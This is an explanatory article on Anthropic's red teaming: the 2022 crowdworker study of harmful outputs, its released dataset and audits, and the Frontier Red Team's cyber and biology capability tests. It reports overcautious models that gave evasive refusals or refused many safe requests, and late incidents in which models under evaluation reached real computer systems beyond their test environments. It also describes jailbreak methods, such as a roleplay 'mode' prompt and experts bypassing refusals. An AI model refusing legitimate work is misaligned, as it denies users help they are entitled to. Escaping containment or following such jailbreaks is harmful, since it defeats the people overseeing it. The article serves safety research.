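# Red Teaming at Anthropic: The 2022 Paper on Harmful Outputs and the Frontier Red Team

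## What is red teaming, and how did Anthropic's 2022 study do it?

Red teaming is testing a system by acting as its adversary. A group called the red team tries to make the system fail, so that its operators learn of weaknesses before an enemy or a user finds them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, has used the term for two kinds of work. In 2022 its researchers published a study in which paid online workers tried to make chat models say harmful things. The Frontier Red Team, a later research group, measures what Claude models can do in areas that matter to national security, such as cyberattacks and biology.

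The term "red teaming" comes from military exercises. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, credit the US military with coining it for war games in which some of a force's own members play the enemy, and they trace the colour to the Soviet Union. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the practice to a Prussian tabletop war game of 1812 with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for its opponent. Computer security adopted it in the 1980s, when, by their account, the US National Security Agency began to use red teams against classified systems. The *red team* entry in the glossary of NIST, a US standards agency, still defines the term in this sense, as an authorised group that imitates an adversary's attack to improve an organisation's defences. By 2020 researchers were urging AI developers to run such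 exercises on their own systems, as in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020).

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, adapted red teaming to language models, the text-generating programs behind chat assistants. They define it as using people or automated tools to probe a model for harmful outputs, then updating the model to avoid them. CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, leaves out the second step, holding that red teaming only measures security and does not improve it. Anthropic combined the two steps from the start because the attacks supplied the data for training safer models, and this shaped much of the study's design.

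### The task

The red team consisted of 324 crowdworkers in the United States, people who do small paid jobs online, and they carried out the attacks between November 2021 and June 2022. Anthropic recruited 307 of them on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour, which put their pay at or above California's minimum wage of $15. Upwork workers earned $20 an hour. Anthropic did not know what specialist knowledge any of the workers had. This matters because a worker who asked for bomb-making instructions, for example, then had to judge whether the answer would work. The data is also less varied than one would expect from 324 people, because about 50 of them produced roughly 80 percent of the attacks.

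Before starting, workers read a warning about sensitive content and agreed to the terms. Ganguli and colleagues instructed them to "make the AI behave badly" and to get it to say obnoxious, offensive or harmful things. They gave workers a short list of example topics and asked them to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per conversation. Workers were otherwise free to choose their attacks. Each worker typed a brief description of the plan, then chatted with an "AI assistant" without knowing which of several models was replying.

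After each message from the worker, the screen showed two possible replies. The worker picked the more harmful one, and the conversation continued from there. Anthropic asked for four such turns but did not enforce the number, and most conversations had between one and four. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success on a scale from 0 ("Not successful") to 4 ("Very successful"). Each task consisted of five conversations, usually on different topics, and workers could do as many tasks as they liked.

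The researchers did not define "harmful" because they considered the concept too complex and subjective. Instead, they let each worker decide what counted. This avoided a rulebook that would have missed harms they hadn't thought of, but it also made the judgments noisy. In a companion paper on the same kind of data, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared crowdworkers' choices between paired replies with those of Anthropic researchers, on a sample that included both helpfulness and harmfulness judgments. The two groups agreed about 63 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

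Showing the worker two replies per turn gave two chances to catch a harmful one, because language models are partly random and the same message can produce a harmless reply one time and a harmful one the next. Ganguli and colleagues estimated that this doubled the chance of getting a harmful reply. That estimate is nearly exact when harmful replies are rare. If each reply independently has a 10 percent chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of the two is harmful is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent. The gain shrinks as harmful replies become more common.

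The other purpose was to produce training data. Each choice produced a pair of replies to the same message, with one marked as worse, and Anthropic could use thousands of these pairs to teach a model to tell better replies from worse ones. But the conversation always continued from the worse reply, so the dialogues got steadily worse. Bai and colleagues had wanted this, so that workers could fully trick and exploit the models, but they came to believe that it made training an assistant to be both helpful and harmless more difficult. They advised others with that goal to continue from the better reply instead.

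### The models

Anthropic used these choices to train a preference model, a language model retrained to predict which of two replies people would favour. It takes a reply and the conversation before it and produces a single number, which Ganguli and colleagues call the harmlessness score. A lower score means a more harmful reply. A model can be harmless by refusing to do anything useful, so Anthropic also trained the preference model on separate judgments of helpfulness. The score therefore doesn't measure harmlessness alone.

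A score means little by itself, but the difference between two scores has a definite interpretation. If reply A scores Δ points more than reply B, the predicted probability that a person will prefer A is

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

Equal scores give 50 percent, a one-point lead gives about 73 percent, and a two-point lead gives about 88 percent. When Bai and colleagues compared these predictions with people's choices, the predictions matched very well for preference models trained on helpfulness alone, while models trained on both kinds of data were slightly underconfident.

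Workers attacked four types of model, each in versions with 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, which are the numbers a model learns during training.

The plain model, used as the baseline, was a general language model with one short sample conversation in its prompt so that it would act as a chat partner. Anthropic added no safety measure to it. The prompted model had 14 sample conversations in its prompt, meant to make it helpful, honest and harmless. Anthropic had developed this prompt for *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). The assistant in the samples is always polite, helpful and accurate, but none of the 14 shows it refusing to help with something harmful.

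Rejection sampling uses the preference model as a filter. For each message, the prompted model generated 16 replies, the preference model ranked them, and the worker saw only the two with the best scores. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead uses the preference model's scores during training. Anthropic adjusted the prompted model's parameters over many rounds so that its replies would score higher, and the trained model then needed no filter. The two methods should produce similar behaviour, but they use compute at different stages. RLHF takes a lot of compute to train and little to run, whereas rejection sampling needs no further training of the chat model but must generate 16 replies for every message. In both cases, Anthropic used a preference model of the same size as each chat model.

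| Model type | Safety measure | Attacks at 2.7 billion | Attacks at 13 billion | Attacks at 52 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | 1,151 | 2,587 | 1,414 |
| Prompted | 14 sample conversations | 2,044 | 2,174 | 17,739 |
| Rejection sampling | Best 2 of 16 replies | 1,445 | 1,263 | 1,273 |
| RLHF | Training towards higher scores | 2,498 | 2,292 | 3,081 |

The 52-billion-parameter prompted model received 17,739 of the 38,961 attacks, about 46 percent, because those attacks also supplied training data. Workers chose between pairs of the model's responses, and Anthropic used their choices to train the harmlessness side of the preference model, which it needed before it could build the rejection sampling and RLHF models that workers attacked next. The other eleven models only needed enough attacks for a comparison.

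### Scoring an attack

Ganguli and colleagues measured each attack mainly by the worker's rating and the preference model's score. An example with invented numbers shows how the two measures relate.

Suppose a worker tries to get the assistant's help forging a doctor's note in a four-turn conversation. In the first turn, the assistant talks about sick leave in general, and its reply scores 1.2. The worker then claims to be ill but unable to get an appointment, and the assistant's sympathetic, slightly too accommodating reply scores 0.4. In the third turn, the assistant drafts the note and scores −1.6. In the fourth, it adds that forging documents can have legal consequences and scores −0.3. The conversation's score is the lowest of the four, −1.6. The worker is pleased with the draft but annoyed by the late warning, and rates the attack 3 out of 4.

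The average of the same four scores is about −0.1, which would make the conversation look unremarkable even though the assistant wrote the forgery, whereas the minimum is the score of its most harmful reply. The researchers report that averaging would not have changed their results significantly. The invented third turn also illustrates the kind of comparison the preference model learned from. If the reply the worker rejected scored −0.5, the gap between the two replies is 1.1 points, and the formula gives a 75 percent chance that a person would judge the draft more harmful.

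Both measures have weaknesses, which is a reason to report them together. Workers differ in what they count as success, and they were rating their own attempts. The harmlessness score is consistent, but it favours the RLHF models because Anthropic trained them to raise this kind of score, a bias the workers' ratings don't have. The two measures tended to move together, though conversations with the same rating could have very different scores.

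Anthropic added a review task to find out whether other people would agree with the workers' ratings. It sampled 500 attacks on the largest prompted model and 500 on the largest RLHF model, and had three reviewers read each transcript. The reviewers rated each attack's success on the same scale from 0 to 4, and they often disagreed. They also labelled its subject with up to two of 20 topic tags.

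### Protecting the workers

The attackers had to think up harmful requests and read the answers, and the reviewers had to read conversations that others had designed to be offensive. Before choosing the procedure, Ganguli and colleagues read research on content moderators and interviewed people who had worked in trust and safety, the departments of technology companies that deal with abusive content. Anthropic conducted the ethical review internally and informally.

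Anthropic protected the attackers mostly by warning them and letting them choose which topics to work on. In the instructions, it described the upsetting material they might encounter and told them to stay within their own tolerance for risk. It also suggested that they take breaks, go for walks, limit their time on the task and switch to less harmful work in between.

The researchers thought the review task could be riskier, so they gave reviewers more support. They restricted the task to Upwork workers, with whom they had a closer relationship, and kept in daily contact with them in a shared Slack channel where reviewers could also talk to one another. Reviewers could preview a transcript and skip it. Anthropic paid them at least $20 an hour, on the advice of the interviewees, who had warned that quotas make the work more stressful. Anthropic still paid the Mechanical Turk attackers, by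 far the larger group, per set, and some of them responded by using a template to produce near-identical attacks.

Anthropic also asked the reviewers to rate how strongly the work made them feel ten emotions, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). Negative feelings were faint, averaging 0.31 for "upset", 0.24 for "ashamed", "nervous" and "afraid", and 0.16 for "hostile". Positive feelings were stronger but still averaged below the midpoint of the scale, from 0.92 for "inspired" to 1.73 for "attentive". Some reviewers added comments, including "These tasks are so fun".

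This evidence is weak because it consists of 49 responses from 15 people, who answered an optional survey sent irregularly through the same Slack channel as their instructions. Anyone who found the work distressing and left is unlikely to be among them. More importantly, the published figures cover only the review task, although Ganguli and colleagues write that the attackers enjoyed their task too.

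In *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues argue that actively helping to produce harmful material strains people in a way that reading it does not. They note that Anthropic's participants were in a good mood, but that other red teamers reported guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts. The content workers in *AURA* (2024) similarly said that the better they were at red teaming a model, the worse they could feel about themselves for what they had made it produce.

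## What did the 2022 study find, and what became of its dataset?

The best-known result of the 2022 study is that larger RLHF models were harder to attack. Ganguli and colleagues found this on only one of their two main measures, the preference model's harmlessness score. The workers' ratings of their own success showed no clear trend with model size.

| Model type | Workers' ratings | Harmlessness score |
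|---|---|---|
| Plain | No clear trend with size | Flat with size |
| Prompted | No better than plain | Flat, and slightly worse than plain at 52 billion parameters |
| Rejection sampling | Hardest to attack | Flat, and hardest to attack, though level with RLHF at 52 billion |
| RLHF | No clear trend with size | Harder to attack as size grew |

The researchers were surprised that the prompted model did no better than the plain one, because they had earlier found that the same prompt made models less toxic. They suggest that the earlier test was easier because it used a fixed set of text openings, whereas workers in the 2022 study could change tactics after each reply.

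Rejection sampling gave the most protection, but Ganguli and colleagues believe that it often did so by making the model evasive. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) later attributed this evasiveness to Anthropic's own instructions, which had workers judge replies on harm alone, so a canned "I can't answer that" could beat a thoughtful answer. A preference model trained on such choices learns to score evasive replies highly, and rejection sampling then selects them.

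Rejection sampling and RLHF both raised the average score, but the worst conversations were still harmful. In one published example, an RLHF model kept helping, partly with invented information, before it refused.

### How reliable are the ratings?

Workers rated about 35 percent of their attacks as successful. Their ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale, with more at 0 than at 4.

To measure how far each attacker and the three reviewers of the transcript agreed, Ganguli and colleagues used Fleiss's kappa, which compares a group's agreement with what chance would produce:

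κ = (P − C) / (1 − C)

P is the share of pairs of raters who agree, and C is the share who would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

The four raters reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32 on the scale from 0 to 4. This measure ignores the order of the ratings, so a 3 against a 4 counts as the same disagreement as a 0 against a 4. When the researchers reduced the ratings to success (3 or 4) and failure (anything lower), kappa rose to 0.49. Excluding the attacker's ratings and comparing only the reviewers' raised it to 0.55. The researchers call this "poor to fair agreement".

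If raters judge 35 percent of attacks successful, two raters would agree by chance about 54 percent of the time (0.35² + 0.65²). A kappa of 0.49 then means they would agree on whether an attack worked about 77 percent of the time.

The ratings also depend heavily on the roughly 50 workers who produced most of the attacks. Some workers repeated "tell me an insulting term for X that starts with a Y", changing only the group and the letter, and each version counted as a separate attack.

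### Did larger RLHF models really resist better?

The main reason to doubt the finding is that Anthropic judged the RLHF models by the kind of score it had trained them to raise. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they expected the training to affect the scores "by design".

This could also distort the comparison between sizes, because each RLHF model had trained against a preference model of its own size. The researchers do not specify which size of preference model scored the finished conversations. If it was the largest, the 52-billion-parameter RLHF model had trained against the model that scored it, while the smaller ones had trained against smaller, weaker preference models. Scores could then rise with size even if the replies people saw from larger models were no less harmful.

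Rejection sampling has a similar problem because it selects replies by the same kind of score. But it also did best on the workers' ratings, so its result has independent support that the RLHF trend lacks.

Disagreement between raters alone doesn't explain why the trend is missing from the ratings. Errors in individual ratings tend to cancel out in an average, and each RLHF model received at least 2,292 attacks. On a scale from 0 to 4, the standard error of an average of that many ratings is at most about 0.04 if the ratings are independent. The true uncertainty is larger because many of the ratings came from the same workers, but a big improvement with model size should still have been visible.

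The researchers also checked whether differences between workers could have produced their results. They fitted a statistical model of roughly this form, once for each measure:

outcome = worker + platform + intent + size + safety measure + (size × safety measure)

The worker term gives each person a separate baseline, so a skilled attacker doesn't make the models they attacked look weak. The platform term separates Mechanical Turk from Upwork. Intent is the preference model's score for the worker's written plan. The last term allows size to matter more for some safety measures than for others, and the main results held with all of these terms included.

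These controls make it unlikely that the RLHF trend came from weaker attackers. They account less well for differences in the attacks, because the intent score measures how harmful a plan sounds, not how clever it is. The preference model was also trained on AI replies rather than people's plans. No control of this kind can remove the circularity, because the outcome is still the preference model's score.

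The researchers also added the workers' ratings to the statistical model that predicted the harmlessness score, and the main results held. Larger RLHF models scored better even when workers rated the attacks as equally successful. The higher scores reflected either an improvement that the workers missed or a difference that they did not think made the responses less harmful.

Anthropic's public summary left out this uncertainty. In a September 2022 memo for policymakers, Ganguli and colleagues reported that RLHF models become "increasingly difficult to red team as they scale up in size". The memo's only chart of model size showed the harmlessness score.

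### What later work found about size

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) call the 2022 finding a weak correlation and point out that three model sizes are too few to establish a trend. They tested many more sizes, using automated attacks that add a string of text to the input. Among models without safety training, larger ones were not consistently harder to fool. In a spam-detection test, attacks succeeded more often against a 6.7-billion-parameter model than against one about 50 times smaller.

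By contrast, among the safety-trained chat versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, larger models resisted harmful requests better. Howe and colleagues think this is because larger models learn more from the same number of training examples. Their results resemble the 2022 pattern, in which size helped only the RLHF models, but do not rely on a score that the models were trained to raise. This makes it more plausible that the 2022 trend was at least partly real.

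The attacker's ability matters too. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, had language models imitate human attackers in more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. Attacks succeeded much less often once the target scored higher than the attacker on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Four early Llama models from Meta resisted attacks far better than their abilities predicted, which the researchers attributed to heavy safety tuning. They forecast that human red teamers will become less effective as models improve.

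Other comparisons find a weaker link. In a large public contest to attack AI agents, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) found little or no consistent relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models and found that larger ones tended to resist better, but with so few models the trend could easily be chance (p = 0.12). Attacks succeeded 62 percent of the time against a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, twice the rate for a Llama model less than half its size. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared recent versions of Claude and found that newer ones were not reliably safer. Size alone is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will resist attack, and its safety training matters more.

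### The released dataset

Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks in August 2022. Each record contains the full conversation, the model's type and size, the worker's plan and success rating, and harmlessness scores for the plan and the worst reply. An anonymous number identifies the worker, and another field shows whether they came from Upwork. Anthropic did not release the preference model that produced the scores.

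Reviewers also tagged the 1,000 attacks they read by topic, so the tags cover only attacks on the largest prompted and RLHF models. The five most common tags were discrimination and injustice, hate speech and offensive language, violence and incitement, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying or cheating, and bullying and harassment. Attacks seeking non-violent unethical behaviour succeeded relatively often, perhaps because they were subtler. Reviewers also used "Other" often, which suggests that the list of 20 tags missed many kinds of harm.

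Ganguli and colleagues also mapped the whole dataset, placing conversations with similar content close together. Requests for advice on committing violence appeared to succeed more often than attempts to get offensive language. In the map, they found a cluster of 916 attacks aimed at getting personal information, such as addresses and social security numbers.

Before releasing the dataset, Anthropic searched it for text in the format of personal data and removed every conversation that matched. The model had made up some of the details, including a nonexistent address, but the researchers could not check others and removed them as a precaution. They warn that the search may have missed some cases.

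The paper's main argument for publishing the attacks was that other researchers could use them to build safety filters, automate red teaming and study how models fail. Few could afford to collect such data themselves. Paying the workers had cost at least $60,000, and engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold. An earlier, smaller set of attacks on chatbots had also proved useful to researchers.

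One argument against releasing the data was that someone could use it to train a deliberately harmful model. This was a realistic concern, because in June 2022 an independent researcher had trained a model on posts from the forum 4chan and later deployed it. The attacks might also work against systems already in use, upset readers or bring Anthropic bad publicity. The researchers regretted having no neutral forum in which to discuss the decision, but they consulted academics and representatives of three companies, who generally favoured release.

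The same online repository contains a second dataset, which Anthropic describes as human preference data about helpfulness and harmlessness. It comes from the companion paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant. Each entry is a pair of texts, one "chosen" and one "rejected", and unlike the attack data, it has no success rating or information about the worker. The harmlessness pairs also came from workers trying to provoke bad replies, so the two datasets have similar content and are easy to confuse.

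### How others used it

Anthropic was an early user of the dataset. *Constitutional AI*, by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, used 42,496 prompts written by red teamers and cited the 2022 study as their source. The number can exceed the dataset's 38,961 conversations because one conversation contains several prompts. A model trained only to be helpful answered each prompt, criticised its own answer against a written principle, and rewrote it. Anthropic trained a new model on the rewritten answers, then had an AI choose the less harmful of two replies, a job that workers had done before.

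The researchers still used the workers' success ratings in testing. They trained a model to predict the 0-to-4 rating a worker would give a conversation, and used it to track whether new models became more harmful during training. They also built a test of 254 conversations to see whether language models could recognise harmful behaviour. To avoid disputed cases, they included only conversations that both the attacker and a reviewer had placed at one end of the scale.

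Developers outside Anthropic mostly used the workers' opening messages. Meta built Llama Guard, a filter that labels messages and replies as safe or unsafe, by taking only the first message of each conversation, generating new replies with a Llama model and having its own red team label the results (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, *Llama Guard*, 2023). The paper calls its source "human preference data about harmlessness" but cites the 2022 study, so it is unclear which of the two datasets Meta used.

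Meta's red team labelled 7,228 of the 13,997 opening messages, or 52 percent, as safe. This may be partly because many attackers began innocently and became more aggressive later, a pattern that a filter trained only on first messages cannot learn to recognise. Meta's list of harms was also narrower than what each worker had in mind.

Ji, Liu and colleagues at Peking University built *BeaverTails* (2023) from more than 28,000 prompts, drawn from Anthropic's attacks and one other source. They too kept only the opening question and generated new answers. Workers checked each answer against 14 kinds of harm, a list partly inspired by the 2022 study, and ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The larger version of the dataset has labels for 333,963 question-and-answer pairs.

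Other researchers used the attacks as a test. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), a study of how safety training changes a model internally, used all 38,961. In February 2024, a Stanford benchmarking project tested several models, including Anthropic's Claude v1.3, on the red team data.

For experiments published in 2025, Howe and colleagues turned the preference data into two tests in which a model had to identify the more helpful or more harmless reply. AIKosh, India's government AI portal, still offered a copy of the data in August 2026, though its *Anthropic HH-RLHF* page recorded only three downloads.

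In a 2023 statement to the UK government, Anthropic reported that one of its red teaming datasets, which it did not name, had "hundreds of thousands of free downloads". Downloads overstate the number of users because one person or automated program can download the same files many times.

### What an audit found

Chehbouni, Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited the preference data, not the 38,961 transcripts. They read a tenth of the replies that workers had preferred as more harmless, about 4,200 in all. Only 11.8 percent were acceptable, meaning the assistant refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. In 44.5 percent the assistant had failed, for example by misunderstanding the question or producing nonsense. The other 43.7 percent were harmful, and workers had chosen them only because the alternative was worse.

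To see what a model would learn from the data, the auditors trained three small, older models on it. These models refused far more unsafe requests than versions trained only on the helpfulness part, but they also refused many safe ones. The model based on GPT-2 refused 61 percent of unsafe requests and 34 percent of safe ones. The refusal rate for safe requests depended heavily on whom they mentioned, at 92 percent for those containing "African American" and 30 percent for those containing "young".

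The auditors suspected that the models had learned to associate certain groups with harm, because terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness data. They removed every example whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms and retrained the models. Refusals of safe requests fell for two of the three models and rose slightly for the third, which partly supports their explanation.

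The audit also criticises Anthropic's decision not to define harm. Some workers asked about violent crime, while one asked what the assistant would write with alphabet soup, and the data gives both the same weight. This objection also applies to the transcripts, since those workers decided for themselves what was harmful. The percentages do not apply to the transcripts, however, because these include failed attacks and replies from better-protected models. The audit is also limited because it labelled each conversation only once and detected refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry".

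### What the attacks missed

Ganguli and colleagues warned that their dataset did not cover every possible attack. They had trained their models partly on Python code, yet no worker asked for harmful software, such as a program to overload a website with traffic. The instructions had not mentioned code, and the researchers were unsure how much more guidance to give.

Anthropic's staff also found a successful method that does not appear in the data. In this "roleplay attack", they exploited the helpfulness Anthropic had trained into the RLHF model by asking it to play a malicious character. When they told it to enter "4chan mode", it produced the kind of offensive material found on that forum. The RLHF results therefore measure only how well the models resisted the methods the crowdworkers tried, and a more inventive red team could have succeeded more often.

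The researchers did not know the workers' expertise, so they also could not tell how dangerous some answers were, such as those on building bombs or making methamphetamine. A worker could count a confident but useless recipe as a success, or fail to recognise a useful one. They suggested asking outside organisations with the relevant expertise to test the models.

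## What does the Frontier Red Team test, and how?

In 2023 Anthropic ran a pilot project that used specialists instead of crowdworkers of unknown expertise. Over six months, leading biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours probing Anthropic's model for information that could help someone acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic published an account of the work in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023).

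The project began with threat models, descriptions of how someone could cause a particular harm. The experts and Anthropic's researchers worked out which information is dangerous, how an attacker would have to combine it, and how accurate and consistent a model's answers would have to be. In the 2022 study, an attack could succeed with a single harmful reply, but building a weapon takes many correct pieces of information, so one alarming answer may mean little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan needs ten correct answers and the model independently gets each one right 80 percent of the time. It will get all ten right only about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰). At 95 percent per answer, that rises to about 60 percent, so modest gains in accuracy can matter a great deal.

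The experts used a secure interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools that Anthropic runs on its public product. They learned to bypass the model's refusals and assessed its answers. Anthropic also developed quantitative tests of the model's abilities.

They found that the model sometimes gave accurate, useful and detailed expert-level answers. This was rare in most of the areas they studied but not all, and larger models seemed more capable. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up someone's efforts to misuse biology more than the internet alone could, and could help them do things they otherwise couldn't. It thought both effects were probably small but growing fast, and warned that the risks could become real within two to three years. It kept the details private because they were sensitive, so outsiders cannot check how often the model gave expert-level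 answers.

Anthropic also tried two safeguards and added both to its public model. Changes to training helped the model distinguish harmful from harmless uses of biology, which reduced dangerous answers. Classifiers, filters that screen a model's conversations, made it harder to collect the long chain of expert information that a weapon requires. Neither safeguard would help with models whose weights anyone can download and retrain, and Anthropic expected that bad actors could bring out dangerous abilities in those models.

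### The forecast in hindsight

The period Anthropic had named ran from July 2025 to July 2026, and its forecast of what models would be able to do held up, at least by its own later judgment. In 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, AI Safety Level 3, although it was unsure whether the model was capable enough to require them, according to gentic.news. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, which reports the model's test results, Anthropic treated the model as able to help people produce known chemical and biological weapons. Some outside researchers thought models had reached this point earlier. In a 2025 paper for the research organisation RAND, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey argued that existing models could already guide motivated users.

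Whether the predicted danger arrived is harder to judge, because the forecast was about models without safeguards and Anthropic had added some. In a September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic listed biological misuse among the activity it had disrupted since December 2025. WDBO reported that one request was for help making a virus more harmful. These cases show that people tried to get such help, but not how much a model without safeguards would have given them.

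### How the team measures capability

The Frontier Red Team grew out of this pilot. Logan Graham was leading the team in July 2026, when he called for industry-wide safety standards (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards*). The team still relies on experts who question a model at length. Their time is scarce and their conclusions are hard to compare across models, so the team also runs tests it can repeat.

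Some of these tests come from security competitions. In a "capture the flag" challenge, a competitor breaks into a deliberately insecure system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, so it is clear who succeeded. The team entered Claude in several competitions during 2025, most of them designed for people. Anthropic reported on its blog that Claude often placed in the top 25 percent but fell behind the best human teams on the hardest challenges.

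Each challenge tests a single skill, but a real attacker must explore a network and move through it machine by machine. The team uses simulated networks to test whether a model can carry out the whole sequence. In biology, the team gives models knowledge tests and compares their scores with specialists' scores. One of these tests, designed by SecureBio, covers troubleshooting common problems in a virology laboratory.

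Uplift trials test more directly whether a model would make its user more dangerous, which high scores on a knowledge test do not show. One group of participants works on a task with the model and another with only the internet, and the difference between their results is the uplift. These trials are expensive and often small. For safety, participants write plans for a weapon without carrying them out, so the results do not reflect the practical difficulties of laboratory work.

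Refusals make it hard to measure what a model can do. A model that knows the answers to ten questions but refuses eight of them would score 20 percent, which reflects its safety training and not its knowledge. Users could find a way around that training, so the developer needs to know what the model can do without it. Anthropic therefore sometimes tests "helpful-only" versions, which are less likely to refuse. In other tests it keeps the model's safety training but switches off the filters and monitoring that protect the public product. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that this is safe only if the test environment properly contains the model. The scores also do not show what an ordinary user could get from Claude.

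### The results of March 2025

Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025), the team's first broad set of published results, covers a year of work and four model releases. In less than a year, Claude went from solving under a quarter of the challenges in Intercode, a set designed for high school competitions, to solving nearly all. Those challenges were public, so a model could have seen the solutions in training. The team wrote new challenges to check, and was confident that the improvement was real.

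On Cybench, a harder public set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about a third of the challenges within five attempts, up from about 5 percent for Anthropic's best model a year earlier. But no model could break through a simulated network of about 50 machines on its own. The team ran that test with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, who helped develop software tools for carrying out the individual steps. With these tools, Claude and other models reproduced an attack resembling a well-known theft of personal data from a credit reporting agency. This suggests the models mostly lacked the ability to carry out and coordinate the steps, and the team expected that better models might soon not need the tools.

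In biology, Claude went from scoring below virologists on the SecureBio test to scoring comfortably above them within a year. It also beat human experts at planning how to copy and assemble DNA, though it was still worse at interpreting scientific figures. Participants in the uplift trial were Anthropic employees and outsiders recruited through the company Sepal AI. Those with Claude produced somewhat better plans for acquiring a biological weapon than those with only the internet, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Some of the biodefence experts who probed the model noticed better knowledge of certain steps, while others found too many critical errors for an attack to succeed.

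Anthropic concluded that its models did not yet substantially raise the risk to national security. The trial supports this conclusion only for novices using models of that time.

### Where these abilities stood in late 2026

The limits on models' hacking ability that the team reported in 2025 did not last. Much of the best evidence comes from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests models separately from their developers. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of the institute's expert-level capture-the-flag challenges. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded on them 73 percent of the time.

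Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete "The Last Ones", the institute's simulation of an attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. The model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Claude had failed the 2025 test, which used a different network but required the same kind of unaided, multi-stage attack.

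A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 could be chance. But the newer version also completed the institute's second network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

These networks were easier targets than many real ones because they had no defenders responding to the attack and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, later in 2026, Anthropic described their overall hacking abilities as the strongest of any model it had released.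 It had also moved on to tests such as ExploitBench, since Claude had solved nearly all of the early challenges.

By 2026, biology tests on which Claude already outperformed specialists could reveal little more about its abilities. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic combined expert probing with two uplift trials and several automated tests. *CB Threat Models*, an independent summary of the model's system card, reports that the model could save even experts substantial time. It also gives Anthropic's definition of a level called CB-1, which a model reaches if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Mythos Preview had probably reached that level. In 2025, Anthropic had judged that its models could not reliably guide such people.

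The next level, CB-2, concerns new kinds of weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 had not reached it, but that judgment depends on a small number of people. In a review of the evidence for Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR noted that the human tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. A model that has the ability may still fail if there are too few testers or they ask the wrong questions, so gentic.news argues that such tests are biased towards finding that a model has not crossed a threshold. It recommends adding intermediate warning levels.

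### How results affect Anthropic's decisions

Test results affect Anthropic's decisions through its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger protections for models with more dangerous capabilities. In earlier reflections on the policy, Anthropic named the Frontier Red Team as one of four teams developing the tests.

At first, the policy relied mainly on thresholds, and a model that crossed one required stronger safeguards. Anthropic revised it in February 2026 to put less weight on yes-or-no answers and more on an overall judgment of risk, according to *Section 2* of the independent summary. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports covering all its models. When it releases a significantly more capable model, it must explain how that model changes the previous report's conclusions. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able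 to request an outside review of these reports, according to Anthropic's log of changes.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, explains changes to the thresholds for new biological and chemical weapons and for automating AI research. It also reveals that Anthropic had a model, "Model 2", that it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of this model than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities" (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Once a model solves nearly every task in a test, a better model gets almost the same score, so decisions rest more on expert opinion and on what staff observe when they use the model.

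Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in which models under evaluation had reached real computer systems.

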